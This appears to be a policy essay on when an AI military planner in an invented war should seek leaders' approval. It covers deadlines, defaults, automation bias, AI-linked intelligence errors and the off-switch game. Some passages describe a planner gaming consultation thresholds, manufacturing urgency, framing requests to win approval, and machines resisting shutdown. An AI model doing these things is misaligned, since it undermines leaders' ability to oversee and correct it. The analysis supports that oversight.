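Feaver and Geers defend predelegation against two alternatives. Legal succession, from the president to the vice-president and on through Congress and the cabinet, could move too slowly in a nuclear war, and few of the successors would be ready to run one. If command instead passed automatically to the next surviving officer, and communications failed and then recovered, several people could each believe they were in charge. Predelegation lets a president set conditions on the authority and take it back when contact returns.

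This authority carried serious risks. A commander who has it needs everything required to issue a valid order, so he can also make an unauthorized attack look authorized to everyone below him, which defeats the purpose of a coded lock. Commanders may also interpret their authority broadly. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the bomber force, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Russians massing planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off.

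The loss-of-contact condition turned out to be weak by itself. Radio links between Hawaii and Washington failed so regularly that Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, had the authority for part of every day. He passed it to officers below him, whose links with Hawaii were just as poor.

Advance instructions can also be far too broad. In 1968 President Johnson's advisers found that the plan to be used if he was dead or missing called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. They recommended letting commanders respond to only one of the two, and keeping the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear.

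The bombers turned back if they heard nothing from the top, but under the Soviet system Perimeter, nicknamed Dead Hand, silence after an attack is supposed to help allow a launch. In the usual account, leaders could switch the system on during a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and lost contact with the high command, it would enable a small crew in a protected bunker to launch the surviving missiles. Accounts disagree about how much was automatic, and most come from former insiders, so the details are uncertain.

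That default is defensible for retaliation after an attack that has plainly happened, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if she dies has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 discussion with two former American officials, covers why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. A's planner, however, would be striking first at B's mainland, and B could cause the silence by jamming a radio.

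### The U-2 over Cuba

Both sides in the Cuban missile crisis faced missing or outdated instructions on 27 October 1962. That morning Soviet radar operators tracked an American U-2 over eastern Cuba. The plane had probably photographed Soviet positions and would soon be out of range. Two Soviet generals could not reach their commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev. Without approval from him or from Moscow, they ordered the missile crew to fire. Moscow had intended its air defences for use against an American attack.

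In Washington, President Kennedy and his advisers didn't know who had given the order, and some thought Moscow was deliberately escalating. Kennedy still held back the reprisal they had agreed on four days earlier, and the next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw his missiles from Cuba.

The Soviet failure was one of authority. The generals faced a deadline, their superior had not answered, and the rules did not plainly stop a deputy from deciding. If their default had been to hold fire, some Soviet positions would no longer have been secret, but that mattered far less than avoiding an American attack.

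Kennedy could wait because American aircraft could bomb the missile site the next day as easily as that afternoon. Waiting did expose other reconnaissance pilots to the same missiles, and historians might judge his patience more harshly if the Soviets had shot down two more planes that evening. His choice supports holding fire when the target will still be there tomorrow, but it offers little guidance to a captain whose ship is about to sink.

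A's planner should therefore store an agreed reprisal as a proposal. When B takes the action A's leaders discussed, the planner prepares the reprisal and asks them again whether to carry it out.

### One decider or several

The first version of A's rule let either the head of government or the defence minister answer. Suppose the planner has an 80 per cent chance of reaching each within 45 minutes, and their absences are independent (these figures, like all those for A's war, are invented). It then has a 96 per cent chance of reaching at least one in time. If the rule required both to agree, the planner would have at most a 64 per cent chance of getting approval in time.

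Requiring both to approve, however, makes bad approvals less likely. This trade-off between missed and wrongful approvals is an example of the always/never dilemma. If each would wrongly approve a particular strike 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both would do so only 1 per cent of the time. The benefit shrinks if they read the same misleading summary.

Letting either person answer also creates a loophole. If the planner may ask the minister after the head of government refuses, the chance of a wrong approval rises from 10 per cent to 19. A refusal by either should therefore settle the request until the facts change. One approval is enough for most actions, but A could require two for an attack on B's nuclear forces, while letting either person stop it alone.

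Deputies need an order of precedence, so that only one of them holds the authority at a time. The list should name people as well as offices, because a deputy who has never seen the planner's requests will be slow to answer them in a crisis. Deputies should not be allowed to delegate the authority further, a rule that would have stopped Admiral Felt. The list should also specify when the authority returns to the person above. A deputy might also have narrower powers. For example, A's third-ranking deputy could be allowed to refuse a strike on the mainland or approve a smaller action, but not to approve the strike.

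### Setting the clock

The leaders' deadline should depend on the action. A's staff can set it by taking the last moment at which the action would still be useful and subtracting the time needed to send the order and carry it out. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that even nuclear decisions may allow minutes in some scenarios and days or weeks in others, so a single deadline for every class of action would make no sense.

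A minimum decision time is also useful. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system attacks. Commanders could waive the minimum, and it would exclude defences that have to react faster. The group worries that an operator with less time can only rubber-stamp the attack. Five seconds may help someone watching a targeting screen, but it is far too short for a head of government who has to think about C's parliament. Her minimum might be ten minutes. If a request reaches her with two minutes left, the planner should treat that as silence and apply the default, because a hurried yes would be worth little.

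The planner also shouldn't be able to create urgency by delaying its request. It should send the request as soon as a listed action enters a plan meant for execution, and A's staff should check how long the action had been in the plan before the planner sent the request.

| Action | Who may approve | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack B's nuclear forces | Head of government and defence minister together | None | Hold for as long as the silence lasts |
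| Bomb the coastal radar | Head of government, or the defence minister if she is unreachable | 45 minutes | Hold, and move the ships out of range |
| Divert a convoy, at the risk of revealing that A reads B's codes | Defence minister or first deputy | 30 minutes | Lesser action: send a plane to "find" the submarine first |
| Fire reserve air-defence missiles beyond the budget during a raid | Any named deputy | 2 minutes | Proceed, up to 12 missiles |

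### Choosing the default

The right default when leaders don't answer depends on what they would probably have said and how bad each mistake would be. If bombing the radar against their wishes is 20 times as harmful as holding back against their wishes, proceeding on silence makes sense only if the chance that they would have approved is more than 20 in 21, or about 95 per cent.

A record of past approvals could easily meet that standard. Rumsfeld approved every strike that air commanders are known to have sent him in 2003. But commanders may have sent him only their best cases, and a planner that could proceed on silence would have less reason to be selective. Silence is also evidence that circumstances may have changed. A head of government who has answered every request for a month and then stops may be in a shelter, or in the middle of talks that the strike would wreck. In either case,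 her past answers are a poor guide to what she would want.

Often there is a better choice than holding or proceeding. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2019, retired admiral James Winnefeld argued that when a president receives an uncertain warning of nuclear attack, disaster becomes more likely if the people involved think they can only launch at once or do nothing. He proposed a third option, "decide under attack". Seeing only two options would also hurt A. With every request, the planner should include a lesser action that keeps the larger one available. The lesser action must itself be checked against the list. Even jamming the radar counts as an attack on the mainland under A's rule and needs the same approval.

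### When holding is the dangerous choice

Holding is a bad default if B can cause the silence. Suppose A's planner holds every listed action whenever it loses contact. B can then protect its mainland, its submarines and its warning network by jamming one link. If the garrison on the island is running out of ammunition, a few hours of jamming could decide the war. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls lost communications the strongest case for autonomy, but also the situation where escalation is hardest to stop, because nobody can recall the machine.

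Narrow predelegation is the best available answer. A's leaders could sign something like this before each phase of the campaign:

> Until 06:00 on Friday, the planner may attack B's missile launchers on the island without further approval if two independent sensors confirm that B is firing on the garrison and the planner has been unable to reach any named authority for 30 minutes on any of three links. It may use no more than 20 missiles. It may not attack B's mainland, any nuclear-related target, or anything outside the island's waters. It must report each attack as soon as it can. The permission ends when contact returns.

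The two conditions come from Eisenhower's instructions. Both are needed because if loss of contact were enough, B's jamming or an ordinary equipment fault would widen the planner's powers, as bad radio links did for Admiral Felt. The permission also covers only a defensive action near the fighting. Feaver and Geers think the case for predelegation is much stronger for defensive weapons, which must work quickly and do less to escalate a war. Directive 20's emergency exception for cyber operations made a similar distinction.

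The expiry time matters more for an AI planner than it did for a general. If the radio fails, leaders can't use it to revoke a permission, but a permission set to end on Friday will still end without a message. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026) makes the related recommendation that credentials for AI in military exercises serve one purpose and then expire.

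This means that if B breaks through in a way nobody foresaw, and only a strike on the mainland would stop it, the planner will hold off and A may lose the island. Leaders who find that unacceptable can sign a wider permission, but they should know that a jammed link and a faulty sensor could then trigger the strike they most wanted to decide on themselves.

### Asking at preparation or at execution

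The bombers' ability to turn back is a reason to ask late. Suppose A's bombers need 90 minutes to fly from C to the radar and can turn back safely during the first 70. If the planner asks before take-off and the leaders use their full 45 minutes, the bombs fall 135 minutes after the request. If the planner asks as the bombers take off, the leaders get 70 minutes to decide instead of 45, and the bombs fall after 90 minutes instead of 135.

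That works only if take-off is harmless, and sometimes it isn't. Time reported that the United States had sent alert bombers into the air during the Suez crisis of 1956 so that they would appear on Soviet radar. B would see A's bombers too. A take-off from C could also do political damage there, even if the aircraft turned back.

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University go further in *Synthesized Command & Control*, published by Breaking Defense in 2026. They call the usual answer, human approval before any lethal strike, "as obvious as it is wrong". By the time an AI system requests approval for a strike, they argue, it has already positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave the human few choices. A's planner could spend three days moving ships within range of the radar, then wake the head of government to decide between bombing the radar and losing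 the ships, a choice the planner's own moves had created.

False information from an earlier step can also spoil a late decision. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recounts CNN's report that the American military was preparing to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran. An analyst using AI had wrongly reported that the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and military planes were in the air before anyone found the error. A leader asked for final approval would have judged the operation on false information. The account rests on unnamed sources and doesn't explain how the analyst used the AI, but the problem would be the same if the analyst had made the mistake without AI.

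Annett and Giordano accept that approving every intermediate step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive. They want designers to build the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weights that shape each decision. This could improve the planner's early steps, but their article reports no test of it. The approach also requires leaders to state in advance how they would trade one aim against another, which A's leaders can't do. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, from October 2026, makes the more modest proposal that allied governments agree now on which judgments should stay with humans.

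A's leaders could require the planner to consult them before a preparatory step if the step itself is likely to alarm B or C, uses up an option on their list, or would make a later listed action hard to refuse. Moving the ships into the radar's range meets the last condition, so the planner would ask on the first day, when keeping them out was still easy. The request would set out the whole plan and identify the intelligence it depends on, including the origin of each report.

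Approval at that stage shouldn't be final, because a lot can change in three days of war. The planner would ask again before execution if the target's record, the casualty estimate or the political situation had changed. Strikes on the mainland would always need a second decision. For other actions, an unchanged plan could go ahead on the first approval, which keeps the number of requests manageable.

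### Checks on the person who answers

All these arrangements assume that the leader who answers is acting properly. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an October article for the research group Forethought, considers cases where that assumption fails. Human soldiers usually obey, but they can question a strange order, delay carrying it out, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. If perfectly obedient machines replace them at every level, whoever controls the top of the chain of command controls the whole force. That might be a hacker, an official staging a coup, or a misaligned AI system.

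Torges proposes carrying over three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command. "Integrity of command" uses authentication and protected communications to ensure that forces act only on genuine orders. "Containment" limits how much of the force any one compromised part can reach. "Soundness of command" checks the order itself, by requiring more than one person to commit the force or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

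A consultation trigger must be protected against forged answers, because someone who can forge the defence minister's "yes" can get an action approved without hacking the planner. To limit the damage from a forgery, A could make each release code work for only one action and give separate planners control of separate parts of the fleet. Neither measure would stop a head of government from ordering the planner to fire missiles at her own parliament, because a planner that always consulted her and followed her answer would carry out the order.

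Torges expects leaders to welcome the first two safeguards, because both protect their control, and to resist the third, because it limits them and usually needs their consent. American nuclear history fits this prediction. Two-person rules and coded locks restrain crews, yet the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. In 2017 Feaver listed proposals to make cabinet members certify some launch orders, and warned that these proposals raised constitutional questions about the president's powers.

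There is also a reasonable military objection to soundness checks. On the invented figures above, requiring two people cuts the chance of timely approval from 96 per cent to 64 per cent, and B could try to lower it further by attacking either of them. A should therefore reserve the requirement for actions where holding is tolerable and a wrong order would be catastrophic. These include attacks on B's nuclear forces and any use of force inside A's own borders.

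A's leaders may never volunteer to require a second approver, but a parliament can insist on one. Feaver credits members of Congress with pressing for coded locks on nuclear weapons. A's parliament could fund the planner only if a second approver is required, and bar the head of government from removing that requirement on her own.

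## Testing the list and keeping approval from becoming a formality

A's leaders have chosen conditions, approvers, deadlines and defaults mostly one rule at a time. Gaps and overlaps show up when someone puts the rules together and tries them on actual proposals. The list below does this for the invented war, using invented figures.

| Entry | The planner must ask before | Who may approve | Time limit | If nobody answers |
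|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces | Attacking any target that intelligence officers have linked to B's nuclear weapons, or any submerged submarine within 100 miles of B's coast | Head of government and defence minister together | None | Hold |
| Mainland | Attacking any target on B's mainland, or any that serves or may serve B's nuclear warning network | Head of government, or defence minister if she is unreachable | 45 minutes | Hold, and move threatened ships out of range |
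| First use | Attacking in, from or through a place or domain that is new to this war, or using a new type of weapon | Head of government, or defence minister if she is unreachable | 2 hours | Hold |
| Civilian deaths | Any attack whose independent estimate reaches ten deaths at the top of its range, or brings the total since the leaders' last review to 40 | Defence minister or first deputy | 30 minutes | Hold |
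| Lasting loss | Any action that A's staff have graded 3 or 4 for its effect on an option the leaders want to keep | Defence minister or first deputy | 30 minutes | Take the lesser action named in the request, or hold if there is none |
| Reserve missiles | Firing reserve air-defence missiles beyond the budget | Any named deputy | 2 minutes | Proceed, up to 12 missiles |
| Merchant shipping | Sinking a supply ship that brings losses since the last review to 5 per cent of B's merchant fleet | Head of government | 24 hours | Stop sinking supply ships |

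If an action falls under several entries, the strictest approval requirement and the strictest default apply. Every entry is subject to the earlier rule's provisions for related attacks, missing or contradictory records, and missiles already approaching A's forces.

### Ten proposals

A's staff can test the list against what the leaders want. The leaders read descriptions of ten proposed actions without seeing the list, and mark the ones they would have wanted to decide. The descriptions include facts that came out later, because the planner's records may have been wrong at the time. The staff then run the same ten actions through the trigger software.

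| Proposed action | Entry that fires | Did the leaders want to decide? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb the coastal radar, flying from C | Mainland, first use, lasting loss | Yes | Hit |
| Divert a convoy, at the risk of revealing that A reads B's codes | Lasting loss | Yes | Hit |
| Attack a submerged submarine 60 miles off B's coast | Nuclear forces | Yes | Hit |
| Sink the supply ship that takes losses to 5 per cent | Merchant shipping | Yes | Hit |
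| Destroy a drone launcher on an uninhabited sandbank that the map counts as mainland | Mainland | No | False alarm |
| Fire a new model of torpedo at a warship in the usual waters | First use | No | False alarm |
| Board a cargo ship from neutral State D, on a report that it carries arms for B | None | Yes | Miss |
| Bomb an island warehouse that has become a school | None | Yes | Miss |
| Swap the positions of two frigates | None | No | Correctly left alone |
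| Shoot down a missile approaching a frigate | None | No | Correctly left alone |

The planner would have sent the leaders six requests, four of which they wanted, and would have missed two other actions they wanted to decide. These proportions are a poor guide to the war as a whole, because the staff picked awkward cases on purpose. Ten proposals chosen at random would probably all have been routine. None of the ten cases tested the entries on civilian deaths or reserve missiles. A fuller test would include at least one case just above and one just below every limit.

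Redrawing the map would remove the request about the sandbank. The request about the torpedo is harder to remove, because an exemption for new models of familiar weapons would also let the planner fire, without asking, a missile that flies much further than B thought possible. The leaders might prefer to put up with an occasional request about a torpedo.

The list missed the cargo ship because A's staff had graded boarding as 1, reasoning that A can release a ship within a day. They considered the ship but not how State D would react. The list needs an eighth entry for any use of force against a ship or aircraft from a country outside the war.

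A new entry would not help with the warehouse, because the list already covered civilian deaths. The problem was an out-of-date record, which produced an estimate of zero. A similar problem seems to have led to the February strike on the girls' school in Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on the inquiry, which found that the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that its systems did not share data. A's rule about contradictory records would fail in the same way if the trigger software could read only one of the two databases.

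There is little evidence that the school strike happened because people trusted AI too much, though it is often cited as an example of that. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human error. According to Keating, Palantir, which makes the targeting system, has since changed it to review its underlying intelligence again before recommending a target.

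### How much of the day the list takes

A leader might read and answer a request in five minutes, but questioning it takes longer, because she may want to call her ambassador in C or ask how old a photograph is. Suppose a proper decision takes 20 minutes. If the list requires consultation on 3 per cent of the planner's 400 daily proposals, it produces 12 requests a day, which take four hours to decide.

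At 6 per cent there are 24 requests. If the leaders still have only four hours, they can spend ten minutes on each, or give 12 the full 20 minutes and leave the other 12 to the default. Doubling the number of requests therefore does not double the number of real decisions, and may reduce it if ten minutes is too short to find what is wrong with a request.

Daily totals also don't show when requests arrive together. If three requests about the mainland reach the head of government at once, she finishes the third after 60 minutes, which is past its 45-minute limit. B could cause this by attacking in several places at the same time.

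The first day of a war is likely to produce the most requests, since almost every place and weapon is new. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. A list that required consultation on 3 per cent of those targets would have produced 30 requests and ten hours of work.

A's leaders can save time by deciding on groups of related targets before the war starts and by sending each request to the lowest-ranking person authorized to answer it. Shortening the list is riskier, because the entries that most often trigger consultation may not be the least important.

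### How a yes loses its meaning

Even a leader with enough time may start approving requests without weighing them. If the first 60 requests were sound, reading the 61st carefully feels like a waste of time. A deadline makes this worse, since approving the planner's prepared option takes less work than finding an alternative.

People also tend to trust information from automated systems too much and to overlook problems the systems have not flagged, which is known as automation bias. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested something close to this in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024). Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images labelled as showing enemies or civilians. They then had to remember what one of the images showed and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot adviser agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their answer.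 When it disagreed, they usually did, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

How much people rely on AI advice seems to depend on their experience with AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and offered some of them advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust the advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A minister who has had one briefing on the planner may therefore be more likely to rely on it too much than one who has had none.

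Both experiments used members of the public, who had no staff to consult and were not responsible for a war, so the size of the effect among leaders is unknown. Research on ordinary chatbots suggests a similar effect. Defense One (2026) describes work at the Wharton business school which found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results. Some relied on an answer even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender".

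This has reportedly happened in war too. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, which Keating cites, reported that early in the Gaza war, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified people as Hamas targets. They did so despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time.

The planner's wording can also influence the answer. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between a response with a certain result and a gamble for dealing with a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the certain result was described as "200 people will be saved", 72 per cent chose it. When it was described as "400 people will die", which is the same outcome, 22 per cent did. A planner that learned from past approvals would learn which wording gets approved, even if nobody had trained it to persuade.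 Approvals should therefore never be used as a reward in training.

### The Chinese cargo ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear weapons components circulated across the military and nearly led American forces to board the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed this in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September.

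Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, recounts what CNN's sources described. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and got the ship's contents wrong. The analyst then had AI write up the result in the usual format of an intelligence report, which apparently made it look like any other report.

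Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that officials decided to look more closely at the underlying intelligence only shortly before the planned boarding, when armed personnel were getting ready and aircraft were already in the air. They found the mistake and halted the operation.

So a human check did stop the operation, but very late, and Keating notes that CNN's report does not show how the error came to light. If a procedure required the check, A can copy it, but the United States may just have been lucky that one officer was suspicious.

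The analyst did not catch the error, and commanders acted on the report as if it were accurate. CNN found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for verifying AI-generated information. Its sources also said similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

The story rests on four anonymous sources, and the claim that the episode "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A Pentagon official neither confirmed nor denied the account to The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*), but declined to discuss specific intelligence reports and said the department was committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence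 inputs".

Neither Schuler nor The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) mentions whether anyone had asked a political leader to approve the boarding. Asking might not have helped. The eighth entry on its list would require A's planner to ask before boarding a neutral ship, but the head of government would read the same false report about nuclear components and probably say yes. Consultation improves a decision only if the leader has information the planner lacks, or if someone has checked the information the planner uses.

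Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source. For A, someone outside the planner's staff should therefore trace the one or two facts on which a request depends back to the original photograph, intercept or document. That person should do so before the aircraft take off, without using the planner's summary.

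### What a request should contain

A request needs to give the leader what she would need in order to refuse. For the radar strike it might read:

> The planner proposes sending four aircraft from State C to bomb the coastal radar on B's mainland. This needs your decision because A has not yet struck B's mainland or attacked it from C, and the radar may also serve B's nuclear warning network. Two intercepts from Tuesday, both read by an intelligence officer, show the radar guiding missiles, but nobody has confirmed what else it does. You could instead keep the ships out of range overnight, jam the radar for an hour while they pass (which also needs your approval), or wait two days, when intelligence officers expect to know what the radar is for. The strongest case against the strike is that B may think A is blinding it before a nuclear attack, and that the strike could lose next week's vote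 on the bases in C's parliament. Waiting until morning would do little harm, but after two days the garrison runs out of ammunition unless the ships get through. If you do not answer by 14:55, the planner will hold the strike and move the ships out of range.

The planner can draft most of this, but someone else should write the case against. A planner that has already rated the strike as the best action of the day is likely to choose objections it can answer. A could give the job to a diplomat and an intelligence officer, or to a separate AI system that isn't rewarded for winning the campaign. The separate system would be faster, but it may overlook the same problem as the planner if both learned from the same data.

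Someone other than the planner also needs to check the alternatives. A planner can make almost any strike look sensible by placing it between a reckless option and a useless one. The officer who writes the case against the strike should be free to add an alternative, and the leader should be able to choose it without starting a new request.

If the leader reads the planner's recommendation first, she may spend the rest of the page looking for reasons to agree with it. The sample therefore contains no recommendation, but she can ask for one after forming her own view. This takes a little more time and makes no sense for the two-minute decision on reserve missiles, so that request would be a single line with two buttons.

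### What to measure

The approval rate is the easiest figure to collect and the easiest to misread. Suppose one request in 100 deserves a refusal. A leader who catches every bad request approves 99 of the 100, only one fewer than a leader who reads nothing. At 12 requests a day, that one refusal would take more than a week to appear. A's staff also don't know how many requests deserved refusal, so even a perfect record of approvals, like Rumsfeld's in 2003, could result from either a careful planner or an inattentive leader.

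Time per decision is slightly more informative. If a request takes four minutes to read and the defence minister answers in 40 seconds, he has not read it. A long delay is weaker evidence that he did, because he may have been doing something else. The staff should also count how often leaders ask a question, pick one of the alternatives or approve only part of an action, since a leader who does any of these has at least engaged with the request.

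A direct test is to plant flawed requests among the real ones. Airports test luggage screeners this way, using software that inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a harmless bag and records whether the screener notices. A's staff could send the head of government a request whose evidence contradicts its conclusion. A 99 per cent approval rate on real requests is a concern if she also approves nine in ten of the flawed ones, but not if she catches nine in ten.

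Planted requests have to be rare, because each takes 20 minutes that the leader could have spent on the war. The network that passes orders to A's forces must be unable to act on planted requests. The staff should tell her that a request was planted as soon as she answers it, so that she does not base a later decision on an invented event. She may also treat a real request carelessly if she suspects it is a test, so most of this testing belongs in peacetime exercises.

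None of these measures detects a miss, because a miss never reaches the leader. Someone has to review the actions that the planner took without asking. If the list fires on 3 per cent of proposals, the planner takes 388 such actions a day, or 2,716 a week. Suppose reviewers check a random 20 a day and find no misses among the 140 they check that week. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the miss rate could still be about 2 per cent, or nearly 60 misses in the week.

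Random checks are therefore too weak on their own. Reviewers should also look where misses are most likely: strikes with estimates of eight or nine civilian deaths, submarines attacked 105 miles from B's coast, and targets whose records changed shortly before an attack. A cluster of actions that fall just short of requiring consultation would suggest that the planner has learned to avoid asking. Reviewers should also read the foreign press, since B's government may announce that A has crossed a line nobody in A had noticed.

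### Exercises and changes to the list

The people who will answer the requests need to take part in the exercises themselves. Busy leaders tend to send stand-ins, but an exercise with stand-ins shows only which decisions the stand-ins would want to make. At least one exercise should begin at three in the morning. In another, the staff should give everyone a convincing false report, as in the case of the Chinese ship, and record who discovers the error and at what stage. The staff should also cut the links without warning, send three requests at once, and confirm that the planner holds when nobody answers.

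The list will need changes once a war begins. After the tenth strike on B's mainland, the eleventh may no longer be a political decision, and an entry that produced one request a week could produce 40 a day. A's leaders could respond by approving a class of strikes in advance, for example up to 15 attacks before Friday on coastal missile launchers that aren't linked to the nuclear warning network. The entry would still apply to every other action it covers.

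Leaders should be slow to delete an entry merely because they have never refused a request under it. Even after 50 approvals in a row, the true rate of refusal could be nearly 6 per cent. Proceeding on silence with a strike like the one on the radar requires a chance of approval above about 95 per cent, and the record could not support that until leaders had approved about 60 similar requests in a row. Sending the requests to a deputy would save the head of government as much time as deleting the entry, and a person would still review each one.

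Adding an entry should be easier than removing one. If an unneeded entry causes a few hours of false alarms, the leaders can remove it the next day, but they may not be able to repair the damage from removing an entry too soon. Either the head of government or the defence minister could therefore add an entry alone and immediately. Removing or loosening one would require both of them to agree, after waiting a day and seeing the reviewers' figures. Every version of the list should carry a date, and the network that checks release codes should reject orders from a planner using an old version.

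Suspending an entry is more dangerous than approving a single action, because it allows strikes that nobody has proposed yet to go ahead without approval. Only the head of government and the defence minister, acting together, should be able to suspend an entry, by an authenticated order that names it and expires within hours. They should report the suspension to a committee of parliament, and they should not be able to suspend the entry on nuclear forces. A field commander who thinks an entry is causing a defeat can request a suspension. The planner can also request one, with figures for the harm the entry has done, but it must keep seeking approval for the actions the entry covers until the order arrives.

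## Letting the planner judge when asking is worth it

In the test of ten proposals, A's list missed the boarding of State D's cargo ship and triggered a needless request to the leaders about a new torpedo. A planner that relied on its own judgment might have handled both cases better. Before each action, it would estimate how likely the leaders were to object and how much harm would follow if they did, then ask whenever their answer was worth more than the delay. Nobody would have to anticipate the cargo ship case, as long as the planner suspected that the leaders cared about D.

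Letting the planner judge when to ask would not have saved the school in the old warehouse. If the record shows no expected civilian deaths, the planner has no reason to ask, whether it follows a list or its own estimate.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected result of choosing after the answer arrives, minus the expected result of the best choice without it. A planner that weighs this value against the downsides of asking doesn't need a list of conditions for when to ask.

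Take a simplified version of the radar strike, with new invented figures. The strike gains 10 if the leaders would approve of it. It loses 200 if they would see a strategic threshold crossed and disapprove. Holding back is worth 0. Asking costs 2, which covers the leaders' time and the bombers' delay. For now, the leaders always answer, and always correctly. If p is the probability that they would disapprove, the choices are worth:

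- Strike without asking: 10 × (1 − p) − 200 × p
- Ask first: 10 × (1 − p) − 2, because A strikes only if the leaders approve
- Hold without asking: 0

| Probability of disapproval | Strike without asking | Ask first | Hold | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 8.95 | 7.95 | 0 | Strike |
| 1 per cent | 7.9 | 7.9 | 0 | Strike or ask |
| 3 per cent | 3.7 | 7.7 | 0 | Ask |
| 10 per cent | −11 | 7 | 0 | Ask |
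| 90 per cent | −179 | −1 | 0 | Hold |

If the planner already favours striking, an answer helps only by stopping a strike that the leaders would have rejected. The expected value of that is 200 × p, so asking is worthwhile only when p is above 1 per cent. Once p passes about 4.8 per cent, a planner that could not ask would hold. The answer then helps by allowing a strike that the leaders want, which has an expected value of 10 × (1 − p). When p passes 80 per cent, that value is too small to justify asking, so the planner holds without asking.

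This is sensible if the planner's estimate of p is right. A planner that puts p at 0.5 per cent strikes without asking. If p is actually 10 per cent, that strike has an expected value of −11, while asking would have been worth 7, so the error loses 18. A planner that puts p at 10 per cent when it is actually 0.5 per cent asks unnecessarily and loses only 1. In this example, an unnecessary request can never lose more than 2.

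This lopsidedness does much to protect a planner that doubts its own estimate. Suppose it thinks that 0.5 per cent is probably right but that the true figure might be 10 per cent. Its decision depends on the average of the two, weighted by how likely it thinks each is, and that average exceeds 1 per cent if it gives the higher figure more than a 1 in 19 chance. A planner that is 94 per cent sure of the lower figure, which would make the strike safe to order alone, should therefore still ask.

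The loss from asking matters as much as the estimate, and B can influence it. If B jams one of the links, or three requests arrive together, the loss might rise from 2 to 5. The planner would then ask only if its estimate were above 2.5 per cent. With an estimate of 2 per cent, it would consult the head of government when the loss is 2, but bomb the radar without consulting her when the loss is 5. If the loss rose above about 9.5, asking would not be the best choice at any value of p.

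### Why an uncertain machine would let people stop it

A planner can also ignore an answer, or avoid giving anyone the chance to answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to let a person stop it. Stuart Russell, one of the four researchers, sums up the worry behind the work as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't reach the goal afterwards.

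Their game has one robot, one human and one possible action. The action has some value to the human, positive or negative, which she knows and the robot doesn't. The robot wants whatever is best for her. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

A rational human lets the action go ahead only when it is good for her. If she stops the robot, then the action would have been a mistake, and the robot loses nothing. Waiting for her decision is therefore never worse than acting or giving up, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

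The robot's incentive to wait is the smaller of two numbers: the chance that the action is good times its average gain in that case, and the chance that it is bad times its average loss. With the radar figures these are 10 × (1 − p) and 200 × p, so the incentive equals the value of information worked out above. The game differs only in that asking carries no penalty. A planner that puts p at 0.5 per cent would ask under those terms, but it strikes if asking carries a penalty of 2.

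The argument depends on the human's choice carrying information about the robot's action. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the robot would learn nothing from being switched off, and it would have no reason to stay exposed to lightning.

### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a small example of an assistance game, in which a human and an AI share a goal that only the human knows. The AI has to learn the goal by watching her, asking her and noticing when she objects. Researchers first called assistance games cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. In more conventional designs, engineers specify a score for the machine to maximise, and an order to stop lowers that score. The AI in an assistance game instead treats the order as evidence about what the human wants.

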